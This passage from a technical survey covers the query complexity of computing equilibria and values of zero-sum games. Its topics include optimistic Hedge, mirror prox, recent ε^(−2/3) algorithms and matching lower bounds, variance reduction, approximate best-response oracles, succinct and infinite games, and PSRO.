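Dziwoki and Horčík expected the result for random payoffs because best replies in such games are already unpredictable. Noise helps when exact best replies lead through a long sequence of small improvements, but otherwise it only makes the replies worse.

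### Cheaper noise in structured games

Many large games are defined by relatively few numbers, and an algorithm can add noise to those numbers instead of to each strategy. In the grid game, one player looks for a low-cost path, and the other chooses one edge and multiplies its cost by ten. Dziwoki and Horčík add noise to the cost of each edge and then run an ordinary shortest-path search. This needs only one random number per edge, although the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Paths that share edges also share noise, so the replies are not exact draws from exponential weights, and the logarithmic bound does not cover this method.

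They tested the same idea on the bigger-number games written in binary, with one random noise value for each final outcome. Double oracle then needed more rounds than with independent noise, but still far fewer than N. They ran the test on the full matrix because a standard solver for the version where players see the state makes the best choice at every state. It would therefore return the highest number as soon as any number with a leading 1 was a best reply, which would remove the difficulty.

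An ordinary best-response oracle can also supply suitable noise if the game has enough structure. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) consider games where the payoffs of any two rows differ by at least δ in at least one of n particular columns. The row player adds a random number of imaginary plays of each of these columns to the opponent's history, then asks the oracle for a best response to the combined history. This takes one oracle call per round and gives regret on the order of n√T/δ over T rounds.

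For example, suppose a table with a million rows has 20 columns that give each row's number in binary. Then n = 20 and δ = 1, so the regret is on the order of 20√T whatever the other columns contain. To approximate the value, the column player needs a similar set of rows. Dudík and colleagues apply the method to auctions in which the seller sets a separate minimum price for each bidder. The number of price combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders, but the regret grows only linearly.

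The hidden game has no such small set. Two rows of adjacent height differ only in columns at the height of the higher one, so each step of the path needs its own column. The number n is then on the order of √N, so the guarantee does not beat the lower bound. *Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes* (2025) avoids the worst case similarly, by considering only collections in which any two functions are clearly different.

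Another condition, a bounded fat-threshold dimension, limits the length of the climb directly. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest staircase in the table, a sequence of rows and columns in which each row beats the columns up to its own position and clearly loses to the later ones. The bigger-number game is one long staircase, and the hidden game contains one as long as its path. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) shows that when this dimension is bounded, best-response oracles alone are enough to approach the value of a game, even one with infinitely many strategies. Assos and colleagues see this result as a justification for the wide use of double oracle methods in large games.

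## How does the cost grow as the required accuracy is tightened?

Most of the bounds in the earlier sections grow like 1/ε², so an answer ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as much work. Part of that work comes from noise in the payoffs, and no algorithm can avoid that part. The rest comes from the way the players react to each other. With exact expected payoffs, better methods reduce the number of queries to about 1/ε, and since 2026 to about ε^(−2/3).

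### What noise costs

In a game with a single cell, the payoff might be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is either 1/2 or 1/2 + 2ε. The value of the game is p, so any estimate with an error below ε tells the two cases apart. After n samples, the expected number of 1s differs by 2εn between the two cases, while the actual number has a standard deviation of about √n/2. The difference can be detected reliably only when it exceeds this standard deviation, which requires n to be more than about 1/(16ε²). A different analysis of the samples would not help, because their order gives no information beyond the number of 1s.

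Estimating a game's value to accuracy ε always takes on the order of 1/ε² samples when the payoffs come from a noisy simulator. A stored table has exact entries, so the noise in weighted random play comes only from drawing the players' moves instead of averaging over them. Matrix-vector queries remove that noise because they return exact expected payoffs.

Even with exact expected payoffs instead of noisy samples, Hedge still needs on the order of log N/ε² rounds. Tsuchiya cites a 2015 result by Syrgkanis and colleagues that for any fixed learning rate, there is a game in which a Hedge player's regret against a best-responding opponent grows like √T.

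### Guessing the next payoffs

Optimistic Hedge differs from Hedge only in that each player guesses that the next round's payoffs will equal the last round's and adds that guess to the running totals before choosing. The row player thus plays row i with probability proportional to exp(−η·(Lᵢ + ℓᵢ)), where Lᵢ is the row's total loss so far and ℓᵢ is its loss in the last round. In the earlier example with η = 1, where row 1 would have lost 1 and row 2 nothing, Hedge plays row 1 with probability 0.27 and optimistic Hedge plays it with probability 0.12.

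The guess is accurate when the opponent moves slowly. A standard analysis bounds each player's regret by

ln N/η + η·ΣC² − ΣD²/(4η).

Here C is the largest change in any of the player's payoffs since the previous round, and D is the total change in the player's own probabilities. The row player's payoffs change only when the column player's probabilities change, and no payoff changes by more than the total change in those probabilities. One player's C is therefore at most the other player's D. With η = 1/2, the last term of each player's bound cancels the middle term of the other's, and the two regrets add up to at most about 4 ln N, regardless of the number of rounds.

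The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the regrets divided by T, so it is at most about (4 ln N)/T. With a million strategies, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes roughly 550 matrix-vector queries, compared with 2,764 for Hedge. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes roughly 5,500, compared with 276,000. Hadiji and colleagues credit Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) with this method of obtaining the 1/ε rate.

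Arkadi Nemirovski had reached the same rate in 2004 with a method called mirror prox, which tests a step before taking it. In each round, the players

1. query the payoffs at their current strategies and take a Hedge-like step to trial strategies,
2. query the payoffs at the trial strategies, and
3. go back to the current strategies and take the step again, this time with the trial payoffs.

The output is the average of the trial strategies. Yurii Nesterov found a third method at about the same time. The largest of the N column payoffs has sharp corners as a function of p, so he replaced it with a smooth approximation that is accurate to within ε and has curvature of about (log N)/ε. Accelerated gradient descent needs about √(curvature/ε) steps, which is again √(log N)/ε.

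All these methods learn payoffs from both sides in each round, Gq for the rows and pᵀG for the columns. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, prove that this is essential. They consider a deterministic algorithm that receives, with each query, the vector Gq for a column mix q of its choice and one full row of its choice. Their hard table has T + 1 rows, which are random vectors at right angles to each other and to the algorithm's queries. Each query reveals one row, so after T queries one row is still unknown, and the algorithm's final mix earns nothing against it. Yet another mix earns on the order of 1/√T, up to logarithms, against every row. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² queries. (The theorem lets the column player put negative weights on columns. Adding the negative of each column to the table turns this into an ordinary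 game.)

Fictitious play and double oracle read only one new row and one new column per round, and they can compute everything else they need from those. If they break ties by a fixed rule, the bound also applies to them, so any such method needs at least 1/ε² rounds on some large payoff matrix.

### Why averages of play stop at 1/T

Optimistic Hedge can need at least about 1/ε rounds to reach accuracy ε, even in a simple game. The row player chooses the first strategy before seeing any payoffs, so some row has probability at most 1/N in it. Suppose that row has loss 0 against every column and every other row has loss 1. The row player then loses at least 1 − 1/N in the first round. The average strategy over T rounds includes this first strategy, so its gap is at least (1 − 1/N)/T even if play is perfect afterwards. For large N, the gap after 1,000 rounds is still at least about 0.001, although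 a single query is enough to find the zero-loss row.

In 2011, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim proved a lower bound of order 1/T for players who see only their own payoffs. In November 2026, Tsuchiya raised it to order (log N)/T for all deterministic players, even if each sees everything the other sees. The proof builds the payoff table while the two algorithms play.

The construction starts with a table of zeros and a vector u₀ with a 1 for every row. In round t, after the players name pₜ and qₜ, the builder picks vectors uₜ over the rows and vₜ over the columns, with entries between −1 and 1, and adds (uₜ₋₁ − uₜ)vₜᵀ/3 to the table. These vectors must meet two conditions.

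- The vector uₜ averages to zero under every row strategy played so far, and vₜ does the same under every column strategy played so far. Terms added later therefore leave all earlier payoffs unchanged, and the algorithms would play the same way on the finished table.
- One row i and one column j keep the entry 1 in every uₜ and vₜ. Every term is then zero in row i, so that row costs nothing. In column j the terms telescope to (u₀ − uₖ)/3, which costs every strategy that the row player used exactly 1/3.

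In every round, the row player could have kept its loss at 0 by choosing row i, and the column player could have gained 1/3 by choosing column j. The sum of their regrets therefore grows by at least 1/3 per round.

The construction lasts only about log₂N rounds, because a vector that averages to zero under the played strategies cannot be 1 everywhere, and only about half of the remaining 1s can be kept in each round. For a million strategies it lasts 15 rounds. With payoffs rescaled to [0, 1], the gap of the average strategies is then at least 2.5/T for all T ≥ 15, while optimistic Hedge guarantees a gap of at most about 55/T. Tsuchiya obtained the final version of the construction with GPT-6 Astra, then revised it and checked the proofs.

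These limits apply to players who are judged on every move. An algorithm that only has to report good strategies at the end can learn from queries to bad strategies and leave those strategies out of its answer. It can also combine what both players have seen. Karmarkar and colleagues discuss two other limits of order 1/ε, but these concern harder problems than matrix games, such as minimising an arbitrary smooth function over the same strategies. The payoff of a matrix game is linear in each player's strategy, so an algorithm can calculate the answer to any mixture of its past queries without making another query.

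### Solving the game while learning the table

In 2025, Karmarkar and colleagues used that freedom to make the first improvement on 1/ε in two decades. Their deterministic algorithm finds strategies with a duality gap of at most ε in any zero-sum game with bounded payoffs. It uses ε^(−8/9) matrix-vector queries, times powers of log N and log(1/ε). In 2026, Karmarkar and colleagues reduced this to ε^(−2/3), again up to logarithms. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which may well determine how the methods compare at moderate accuracy.

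| ε | Hedge, 1/ε² | Optimistic Hedge, 1/ε | 2025, ε^(−8/9) | 2026, ε^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 3,600 | 460 |
| 0.000001 | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 215,000 | 10,000 |

The main idea is that each query either brings the algorithm closer to the solution or reveals a large component of the table. Mirror prox takes short steps because a long step is safe only if the payoffs change little along the way. The new method takes longer steps than the theory allows and then checks the payoffs. If they changed little, the step counts as progress. Otherwise, the step has found a direction for each player along which the table has a large component, which the algorithm records. From then on, it calculates this part of the payoffs itself and uses queries only for the rest.

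At most 1/τ² such discoveries can occur, where τ is the smallest size at which a component counts as large. If each entry Gᵢⱼ is multiplied by √(pᵢqⱼ), where p and q are the current strategies, the squares of the results add up to the average squared payoff under p and q, which is at most 1. Recording each discovered component reduces the sum of squares of the unknown part by at least τ².

The multiplied table describes the game well only while every probability stays within a constant factor of its current size. The algorithm therefore solves a chain of easier games, each of which penalises both players for moving away from the previous solution. A binary search sets the strength α of the penalty so that they move neither too little nor too far. Each game takes about τ/α progress steps and at most 1/τ² discoveries. The total is smallest when τ is the cube root of α, which makes both about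 α^(−2/3). With α = 0.001, that is about 100 steps of each kind, compared with about 1,000 steps for ordinary mirror prox.

The 2025 algorithm needs about ε^(−2/3) of these easier games. With its best setting, each game takes about ε^(−2/9) queries, so the total is about ε^(−8/9) queries. For ε = 0.001, this means about 100 games with four or five queries each.

Learning the table afresh for every game wastes queries, but reusing earlier discoveries is hard because the factors √(pᵢqⱼ) change as the strategies move. The 2026 algorithm writes the current multiplied table as a sum of changes between earlier stages and keeps an approximation of each change. It arranges the stages like a binary tree, so each sum includes only a logarithmic number of changes. A new outer loop also limits how much the strategies move in total. On average, each easier game then needs only a logarithmic number of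 queries.

### A matching lower bound

Up to logarithmic factors, no deterministic algorithm can do better than ε^(−2/3) on all large tables. Kornowski and Shamir first proved a weaker bound of ε^(−2/5) for zero-sum games and later improved it.

Their table, like Tsuchiya's, is a sum of terms that the construction fixes one query at a time. For T queries it has the form

(v₀ − v₁)u₁ᵀ + (v₁ − v₂)u₂ᵀ + … + (v_{T−1} − v_T)u_Tᵀ + v_T·u_{T+1}ᵀ.

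The vector v₀ has the same small positive entry α in every row. The other vectors are random and orthogonal to all earlier queries, so each query reveals only one more term. A column player who knew all the u vectors could weight them equally. The v vectors would then cancel, leaving v₀, which gives a positive payoff against every row. But the algorithm's queries never reveal the last direction, u_{T+1}, and its answer omits it. The remainder is a random vector large enough to outweigh α, so the column player's payoff is zero or negative against at least one row.

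The construction must outweigh α while keeping the entries bounded, which requires α to be about 1/T. Spreading the column player's weight over T + 1 directions reduces the value of the game by another factor of √T, to about T^(−3/2). The algorithm's answer falls short by at least that much. Setting ε = T^(−3/2) gives T = ε^(−2/3).

The construction needs about T columns and T²·log T rows, so the bound does not apply to small tables. It also relies on predicting the algorithm's next query, which is impossible if the algorithm uses random numbers. It is not known whether random choices could reduce the number of matrix-vector queries. Kornowski and Shamir also expect their technique to bound how many times an algorithm must switch between row queries and column queries. If so, sending a large batch of row queries or column queries at once would not get around the bound.

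### What a small table costs

For a fixed table, ε^(−2/3) eventually exceeds N as ε shrinks, but N queries are enough to reveal every entry. Hadiji and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least N/2 − 1 queries to guarantee an exact equilibrium for every N-by-N table, or 499,999 when each player has a million strategies.

Hadiji and colleagues use hard tables in which every equilibrium uses all the rows and columns. All columns then earn the same amount against the equilibrium strategy p, so pᵀG is a multiple of the vector of 1s. They show that if one p is an equilibrium strategy for every table that fits the answers so far, then some weighted sum of those answers must equal that multiple of the vector of 1s. An adversary prevents this by changing the table very slightly before each answer. Each change must leave earlier answers the same, which uses up two dimensions per query, so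 the adversary can continue for about N/2 queries.

For approximate equilibria, the same technique gives a lower bound on the order of log(1/(Nε))/log N, which holds only when ε is below about 1/N⁴. With a thousand strategies and ε = 10⁻⁵⁰, the bound shows only that at least three queries are needed. The review also covers algorithms whose query count grows only like log(1/ε), multiplied by a constant that depends on the table. For the identity matrix that constant is at least on the order of N, so these algorithms do no better than reading the whole table.

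At constant accuracy, the number of strategies N matters a little. Tsuchiya uses the adaptive construction to prove that any deterministic algorithm with a gap of at most 1/12 needs at least on the order of log N queries. If an algorithm found a good answer after very few queries, two players could repeat that answer for the remaining rounds, and their regrets would be smaller than the construction allows. For a million strategies, the proof shows only that at least two queries are needed, but unlike the ε^(−2/3) bound, this bound grows with N.

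A single matrix-vector query can identify the whole table if the entries come from a known countable set. Hadiji and colleagues prove this by choosing the query's probabilities at random, so that with probability 1 no two tables with entries from the set give the same answer. Tables of 0s and 1s, which supplied most of the lower bounds in earlier sections, therefore cannot be used to prove lower bounds for these queries, so the constructions above use arbitrary real entries and fit them to the algorithm's queries.

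A bound that counts queries assumes answers with unlimited precision. The one-query trick for a 0–1 table needs one binary digit for each row, but an ordinary double-precision number holds only 53. At that precision, each query would reveal about 53 rows, so a table with a million rows would take about 19,000 queries.

### Combining exact payoffs with samples

Running time tells a different story from query counts. Each matrix-vector query on a full table takes on the order of N² steps, so mirror prox takes about N²/ε steps in total. Weighted random play with drawn moves takes about N/ε², ignoring logarithms. Carmon, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games*, combine the two. Their running time is, up to logarithms,

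nnz + √(nnz·n)/ε,

where nnz is the number of nonzero entries and n is the larger of the two numbers of strategies. For a full N-by-N table this is N² + N^1.5/ε.

The algorithm occasionally computes the exact payoffs pᵀG for a reference strategy p₀. For a nearby strategy p, it estimates only the change from those payoffs. It draws a row i with probability proportional to |pᵢ − p₀ᵢ|, multiplies that row's entries by the total change in probability, and adds the results to the exact payoffs, or subtracts them if the row's probability fell. If p differs from p₀ only by moving 0.01 of probability from one row to another, the total change is 0.02, and the random correction to each payoff lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Estimating the payoffs by drawing a row from p itself could give any number between 0 and 1. The noise therefore shrinks as p approaches p₀.

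As in the methods above, a penalty of strength α keeps the players near the reference, and the algorithm solves about α/ε such problems. Each problem takes two exact passes through the table and about 1/α² sampled steps, each of which reads one row and one column. The best α makes the exact passes and the sampled steps take the same amount of computation. For a million strategies, this α is about 0.0014, and half a million sampled steps take as much computation as one pass through the table.

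| ε, for N = 1,000,000 | Weighted random play, N/ε² | Mirror prox, N²/ε | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ | 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |
| 0.00001 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

Drawing moves takes the least computation until ε falls to about 1/√N. Below that, variance reduction takes less, and at very high accuracy linear programming takes the least. Carmon and colleagues compare their variance-reduction method with interior-point methods, whose best theoretical running time is about N^2.37·log(1/ε), where 2.37 is approximately the exponent of fast matrix multiplication. By this comparison, variance reduction is fastest for a million strategies when ε is between about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

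The newest query bounds do not change this ranking. Even ignoring the work between queries, ε^(−2/3) matrix-vector queries on a full table would take about N²·ε^(−2/3) steps. That is more than N^1.5/ε unless ε is below N^(−1.5), which is 10⁻⁹ for a million strategies. The query bounds matter more when a query takes little computation, for example when a formula gives all the expected payoffs at once.

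Variance reduction needs exact matrix entries to recompute the reference payoffs. With a noisy simulator, the reference payoffs would contain errors, and the coin-toss argument would apply again.

### Best responses without payoffs

When one player has a fixed number of strategies and the other has n, the method in *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018) finds an ε-equilibrium from best responses alone, without seeing any payoffs. The number of calls is polynomial in n and log(1/ε). The result covers all two-player games, not only zero-sum ones, and gives a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which neither player ever uses a strategy that is more than ε worse than the best one.

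If the row player has two rows, a mixed strategy is a number between 0 and 1. A column that is a best reply at two points is also a best reply everywhere between them, because its payoff lead over every other column is linear. The line from 0 to 1 therefore splits into at most one interval for each of the n columns, and binary search locates the ends of these intervals to within ε in about n·log(1/ε) calls to the best-response oracle. With more rows, the intervals become convex regions, and the algorithm works through slices of lower dimension. The column player's mixtures have many dimensions but split into only a few regions, at most one for each row, and a second algorithm handles that case. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the two maps of best-reply regions are enough to compute an approximate equilibrium.

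A finite number of calls usually cannot determine an exact equilibrium, because the calls only narrow down where a boundary lies. They cannot determine the exact value either, as the first section showed.

In a zero-sum game, an algorithm that can also read payoffs doesn't need most of the best-response map. With two rows, it keeps a range of possible weights for row 1, asks for the best column against the mix at the midpoint, and reads that column's two entries. If the payoff is larger in row 1 than in row 2, some optimal mix puts no more weight on row 1 than the current mix does. Otherwise, some optimal mix puts no less. Each call therefore halves the range. Ten calls and twenty payoff reads bring the row player's guaranteed upper bound on the payoff to within 0.001 of the value, however many columns the game has. For m rows, methods such as repeatedly cutting the remaining region through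 its centre of gravity need on the order of m·log(1/ε) calls. This doesn't contradict the √N lower bound, because the hard games for that bound have N strategies for each player.

### The methods side by side

The table leaves out constants, and logarithms wherever a larger factor is present. The entries are worst-case guarantees for games with N strategies per player unless otherwise noted in the row.

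| Method | Access | Cost measure | Dependence on N | Dependence on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Best responses | Rounds | Through the exponent of 1/ε | Up to ε^(−N) with adversarial ties |
| Double oracle | Best responses, payoff queries | Rounds | Up to 2N − 1 | None, the answer is exact |
| Hedge | Matrix-vector queries | Queries | log N | 1/ε² |
| Weighted random play | Payoff queries | Payoffs read | N | 1/ε² |
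| Weighted random play with bandit feedback | One noisy payoff per round | Rounds | N | 1/ε² |
| Hazan and Koren | Best responses, payoff queries | Running time, one step per call | √N, if the proof can be completed | 1/ε² |
| Optimistic Hedge, mirror prox | Matrix-vector queries | Queries | log N | 1/ε |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | Matrix-vector queries | Queries | Powers of log N | ε^(−8/9) |
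| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | Matrix-vector queries | Queries | Powers of log N | ε^(−2/3) |
| Recovering the whole table | Matrix-vector queries | Queries | N | None, the answer is exact |
| Carmon and colleagues | Whole table | Running time | N² plus a term in N^1.5 | 1/ε, on the N^1.5 term only |
| Interior-point methods | Whole table | Running time | N^2.37 | log(1/ε) |
| Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío | Best responses only | Oracle calls | Polynomial, if the other player's number of strategies is fixed | Polynomial in log(1/ε) |

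## What happens when the oracle is only approximate or the game is too large to list?

The earlier guarantees for best-response oracles assume that every reply is an exact best response. In large games, a program often has only a nearly best reply, or the best one that a training run found. The conclusions we can still draw about the value depend on whether we know how far the reply may fall short.

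### What an imperfect reply does to the bracket

Suppose each oracle returns a reply whose payoff is within β of the best. If the column player's reply to p earns 0.52, the best column earns at most 0.52 + β, and the value of the game can be no higher. If the row player's reply to q costs 0.48, the value is at least 0.48 − β. With β = 0.03, the bracket on the value runs from 0.45 to 0.55, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 if the same replies were exact. Even when p and q form an exact equilibrium, the bracket can be 2β wide.

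Without the correction, the bracket can exclude the value with no sign of an error. In the two-by-two game, whose value is 1/3, columns 1 and 2 have expected payoffs of 1/2 and 1/4 against the uniform p. An oracle with β = 1/4 may return column 2. If the other oracle correctly answers the uniform q with row 2, whose expected payoff is also 1/4, the floor and the ceiling are both 1/4. The computed gap is then zero, as at an exact equilibrium, but the value is outside the bracket. The corrected bracket, from 0 to 1/2, contains it.

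Wang and colleagues note that if one player's reply is within ε₁ of the best and the other's is within ε₂, the estimated gap is off by at most ε₁ + ε₂. A program needs to check the gap even after it has found every strategy that some equilibrium uses, because it may still mix them in the wrong proportions.

If β is unknown, the reply proves only that p concedes at least 0.52. The search may have missed a column of 1s, in which case the value is 1. A learned reply can therefore show that a strategy is weak but not that it is strong, and it gives no guaranteed estimate of the value.

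### Imperfect replies during play

Small shortfalls do not accumulate over a run. Let the row player use Hedge, and let the column player see each mix pₜ and answer it with a column within σ of the best. No fixed column can beat these replies by more than σ per round, so the column player's regret per round is at most σ. The duality gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two regrets per round, which is at most

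√(ln N/(2T)) + σ.

With a million rows, the first term falls to 0.1 after 691 rounds. If σ = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12, and the value lies between 0.1 below and 0.02 above the average payoff. Fortnow and colleagues use the same argument for games with exponentially many strategies.

This method needs an oracle for only one player. The other player must have few enough strategies for the method to store a weight for each, as is usual in search games.

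### Oracles that are right within a factor

For many hard scheduling and routing problems, the known fast algorithms guarantee a cost within some factor of the lowest. Hellerstein and colleagues study games with positive payoffs in which the row player has such an algorithm as its oracle. The oracle's reply to any q costs at most α times as much as the best reply, where α is at least 1. If the oracle's reply costs L, the best reply costs at least L/α, so L/α is a valid lower bound on the value of the game.

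This is provably enough to find α-optimal strategies for both players in polynomial time. The row player's strategy guarantees an expected cost of at most αv, and the column player's guarantees at least v/α. When α = 1, the strategies are exactly optimal.

The proof uses the column player's linear program, which has one constraint for each row and may therefore have n! of them. The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without a list of the constraints. It proposes a mix q and a target w, and needs only a procedure that finds a row costing less than w against q. The oracle does this. If its reply costs less than w, that row is a violated constraint. If not, every row costs at least w/α. A binary search over w ends with a number that satisfies

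w/α ≤ v ≤ w.

The algorithm then finds the row player's strategy by solving a small linear program that contains only the rows the oracle returned.

Hellerstein and colleagues include this method only for its theoretical interest, because the ellipsoid method is very slow. Their practical algorithm keeps weights on the column player's n strategies, much like Hedge, and guarantees an approximation factor of α(1 + ε) after on the order of αn·ln n/ε² rounds.

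The number of rounds grows with n, not just with ln n, because getting within a given percentage of the value is stricter than getting within the same percentage of the payoff range. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table with 1,000 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else has value 1.999. A row player who mixes k rows plays at least one of them with probability 1/k or more, and so pays at least 1 + 999/k on average when the column player picks the matching column. Getting within 10% of the value therefore takes at least 834 rows, while getting within 10% of the payoff range takes only 10. Each round adds at most one row to the mix, so these are also the minimum numbers of rounds.

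### A search game with rules about the order

In the box game of the first section, the searcher's best reply was to sort the boxes by hiding probability divided by cost. Now suppose some boxes stand in front of others and the searcher has to open the front ones first. Finding the cheapest permitted order is NP-hard, but several fast algorithms find an order that costs at most twice as much as the cheapest. Hellerstein and colleagues conclude that 2-optimal strategies for both players can be found in polynomial time.

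The three boxes from the first section have costs 1, 2 and 4. If the third box blocks the first, three orders remain. The table gives the search cost for each hiding place.

| Order of search | Object in first box | Object in second box | Object in third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, first, second | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Third, second, first | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Second, third, first | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The hider never gains by using the third box, because the first box gives the hider at least as high a payoff in every order. The best hiding strategy uses the first box with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 2/7. The searcher's best strategy uses the top order with probability 5/7 and the bottom order with probability 2/7. These strategies guarantee each side a value of 39/7, or about 5.57, compared with 5 when any order is allowed.

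An oracle with α = 2 might answer the optimal hiding strategy with the middle order, which costs 6.71. Half of that, 3.36, is a valid lower bound on the value of the game, whereas 6.71 itself would be too high. The upper bound has no such error because a program can check all three of the hider's boxes. A searcher who always uses the middle order has a cost of at most 7, so the value lies between 3.36 and 7.

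Other search games differ mainly in how hard the searcher's best reply is to find.

| Game | Searcher's best reply | What the oracle guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in any order | Sort by a ratio | Exact |
| Boxes with rules about the order | NP-hard scheduling problem | Factor 2 |
| Search that spreads outwards from the root of a tree | Scheduling problem with a fast solution | Exact |
| Limited search budget, and the hider may escape when found | Knapsack problem | Any factor above 1 |
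| Two objects hidden in boxes | Complexity unknown | None |

In practice, the algorithm needs far fewer rounds than the theory prescribes. On random box games with five boxes and a target factor of 1.05, the weights algorithm stopped after an average of 16,933 rounds, although its floor and ceiling were already within that factor after 970. With a target factor of 2, it stopped after an average of 66 rounds, and the hider's and searcher's strategies were then only 0.4% and 4.8% from optimal. Hellerstein and colleagues observe that using the looser target was usually the faster way to get within 5%.

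### Games defined by a small circuit

In a succinct game, a small Boolean circuit computes the payoffs. The circuit takes a row number and a column number in binary and outputs the entry, 0 or 1. With 100 bits for each player, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns, but a circuit of a few thousand gates can define it. Computing the exact value is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can do it for every such game in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

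Fortnow and colleagues give a randomized approximation algorithm that uses an NP oracle, which decides whether a given circuit outputs 1 on some input. The algorithm is the one-sided version of Hedge described above, with each step adapted to work without a list of the rows.

1. The row player's mix is too long to write down, but the circuit and the columns played so far determine it completely. The program stores only that list of columns.
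2. The program draws rows from the mix. A known method uses an NP oracle to pick a uniformly random solution of any condition that is easy to check. Here the solutions are pairs (i, r), where r is a whole number no larger than the weight of row i, suitably scaled. Heavier rows appear in more pairs, so the first half of a random pair is a row drawn with the correct probability.
3. The program looks for a good column against the sampled rows. It asks the oracle whether any column has a total of at least w on the sample, finds the largest such w by binary search, and then finds the column's number in the same way. By Hoeffding's inequality, this column is probably within σ of the best reply to the full mix.
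4. At the end, the program draws a short list of rows from the average mix. It estimates the value and asks the oracle whether any column does too well against the list of rows, or any row too well against the list of columns. If so, it reports failure and can start again.

With 100-bit moves, the Hedge bound requires 3,466 rounds for a regret of 0.1 per round, and the list of columns then takes up about 43 kilobytes. The last step ensures that any value the algorithm reports is correct to within the stated error, though with small probability the algorithm reports failure instead.

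Fortnow and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, when one of the two is known to be true, is complete for the complexity class promise-S₂ᵖ. This class contains the questions that two rivals can settle by each submitting one message to a fast checker without seeing the other's. If the answer is yes, the first rival has a message that wins against everything the second could submit, and if it is no, the second has such a message. The payoff table therefore has either a column of all 1s or a row of all 0s, so every such question is already a succinct game with value 1 or 0. The problem is itself in the class because the rivals can submit the short lists of strategies that Lipton and Young proved to exist.

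Removing the random choices would be hard, because a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that approximated these values with an NP oracle would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle have no polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists have long tried to prove this.

Approximating the value within a factor is harder still, because it requires telling a value of zero from a tiny positive one. Suppose the row player names y, the column player names z, and the payoff is 1 if the pair passes some fast test. If some y fails with every z, the row player names it and the value is 0. If every y passes with at least one z, a column player who picks a random 100-bit z earns at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰. An estimate within a factor of 2 must distinguish these cases, unlike one with an error of 0.01, so it would determine whether every y has a matching z. Complexity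 theorists believe the previous algorithm cannot answer this type of question. The best known upper bound for approximation within a factor is polynomial memory.

This difficulty does not arise in the search games because their payoffs are positive and the hider has only n strategies. In a succinct game, an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of strategies takes time exponential in the size of the circuit.

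### Games with infinitely many strategies

An infinite game may have no value. In one such game, each player names a whole number, and the column player receives 1 for the larger number, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. For any row mix p, there is some M that the row player's number exceeds less than 1% of the time, so a column player who names M + 1 earns at least 0.99. Larger choices of M bring this as close to 1 as desired, so the ceiling for every p is 1. By the same reasoning, the floor for every column mix q is 0. The lowest ceiling is therefore above the highest floor, and the minimax theorem fails.

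If the numbers stop at N, the value is 1/2 for every N. The infinite game has no value. Double oracle would keep adding larger numbers forever, and the midpoint of its bracket, 1/2, would wrongly look like a reasonable estimate.

Assos and colleagues give conditions under which oracles are enough. When a player has infinitely many strategies, there may be no best reply, so their oracle returns a strategy whose payoff is within ε of the supremum. Their algorithm is a version of double oracle in which the players take turns. The row player solves the game with all rows but only the columns found so far, and adds the rows that this solution uses. Then the column player does the same with the roles reversed. The algorithm stops when the value of the restricted game barely changes. It solves each half-restricted game by having the player with the finite list use multiplicative weights while the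 other replies through the oracle.

For example, both players name a point between 0 and 1, and the row player pays the distance between them. Both start at 0.

1. The row player cannot improve on 0. The column player adds the point 1, and the value of the restricted game rises to 1.
2. The row player adds the point 1/2, which is at distance 1/2 from both 0 and 1, so the value falls to 1/2. The column player cannot raise it by adding more points, and 1/2 is the value of the full game.

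(The published stopping rule ends the run as soon as either player fails to move the value. In this example it would stop in round 1 with a duality gap of 1. The row player's half of the test is valid only from round 2, when the list of columns is no longer arbitrary.)

The algorithm always ends if the game's fat-threshold dimension, the length of its longest staircase of strategies, and a few related dimensions are finite. In the distance game, two points closer than ε have payoffs within ε of each other, so a staircase with steps of height ε has at most about 1/ε + 1 strategies. In the game of naming larger numbers, the staircase can continue forever. According to Assos and colleagues, the exact conditions for an infinite game to have a value were still unknown in 2023.

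Assos and colleagues prove a finite but enormous bound on the number of oracle calls. One form of it is exp(C·d/ε²), where C is an unspecified constant and d is roughly the number of errors of size ε that an opponent can force on a learner. Even with C = d = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁴³. They point out that some exponential growth in d is unavoidable, because d is at most about log₂N in a game with N strategies, while Hazan and Koren's lower bound is on the order of √N.

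### Learned replies in large games

Poker, Go and similar games are finite, but their tables are far too large to search for an exact reply. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). But if one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a one-player problem, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, can be used to look for a good reply.

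Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in 2017, is the double oracle algorithm with this kind of learned reply. It fills in the small table by simulating games between the players it has trained so far.

PSRO has two sources of error. The bounds from the section on sampled payoffs limit the simulation error. The trained reply also falls short of a best response by the unknown β from the start of this section, and simulating more games does not reduce β.

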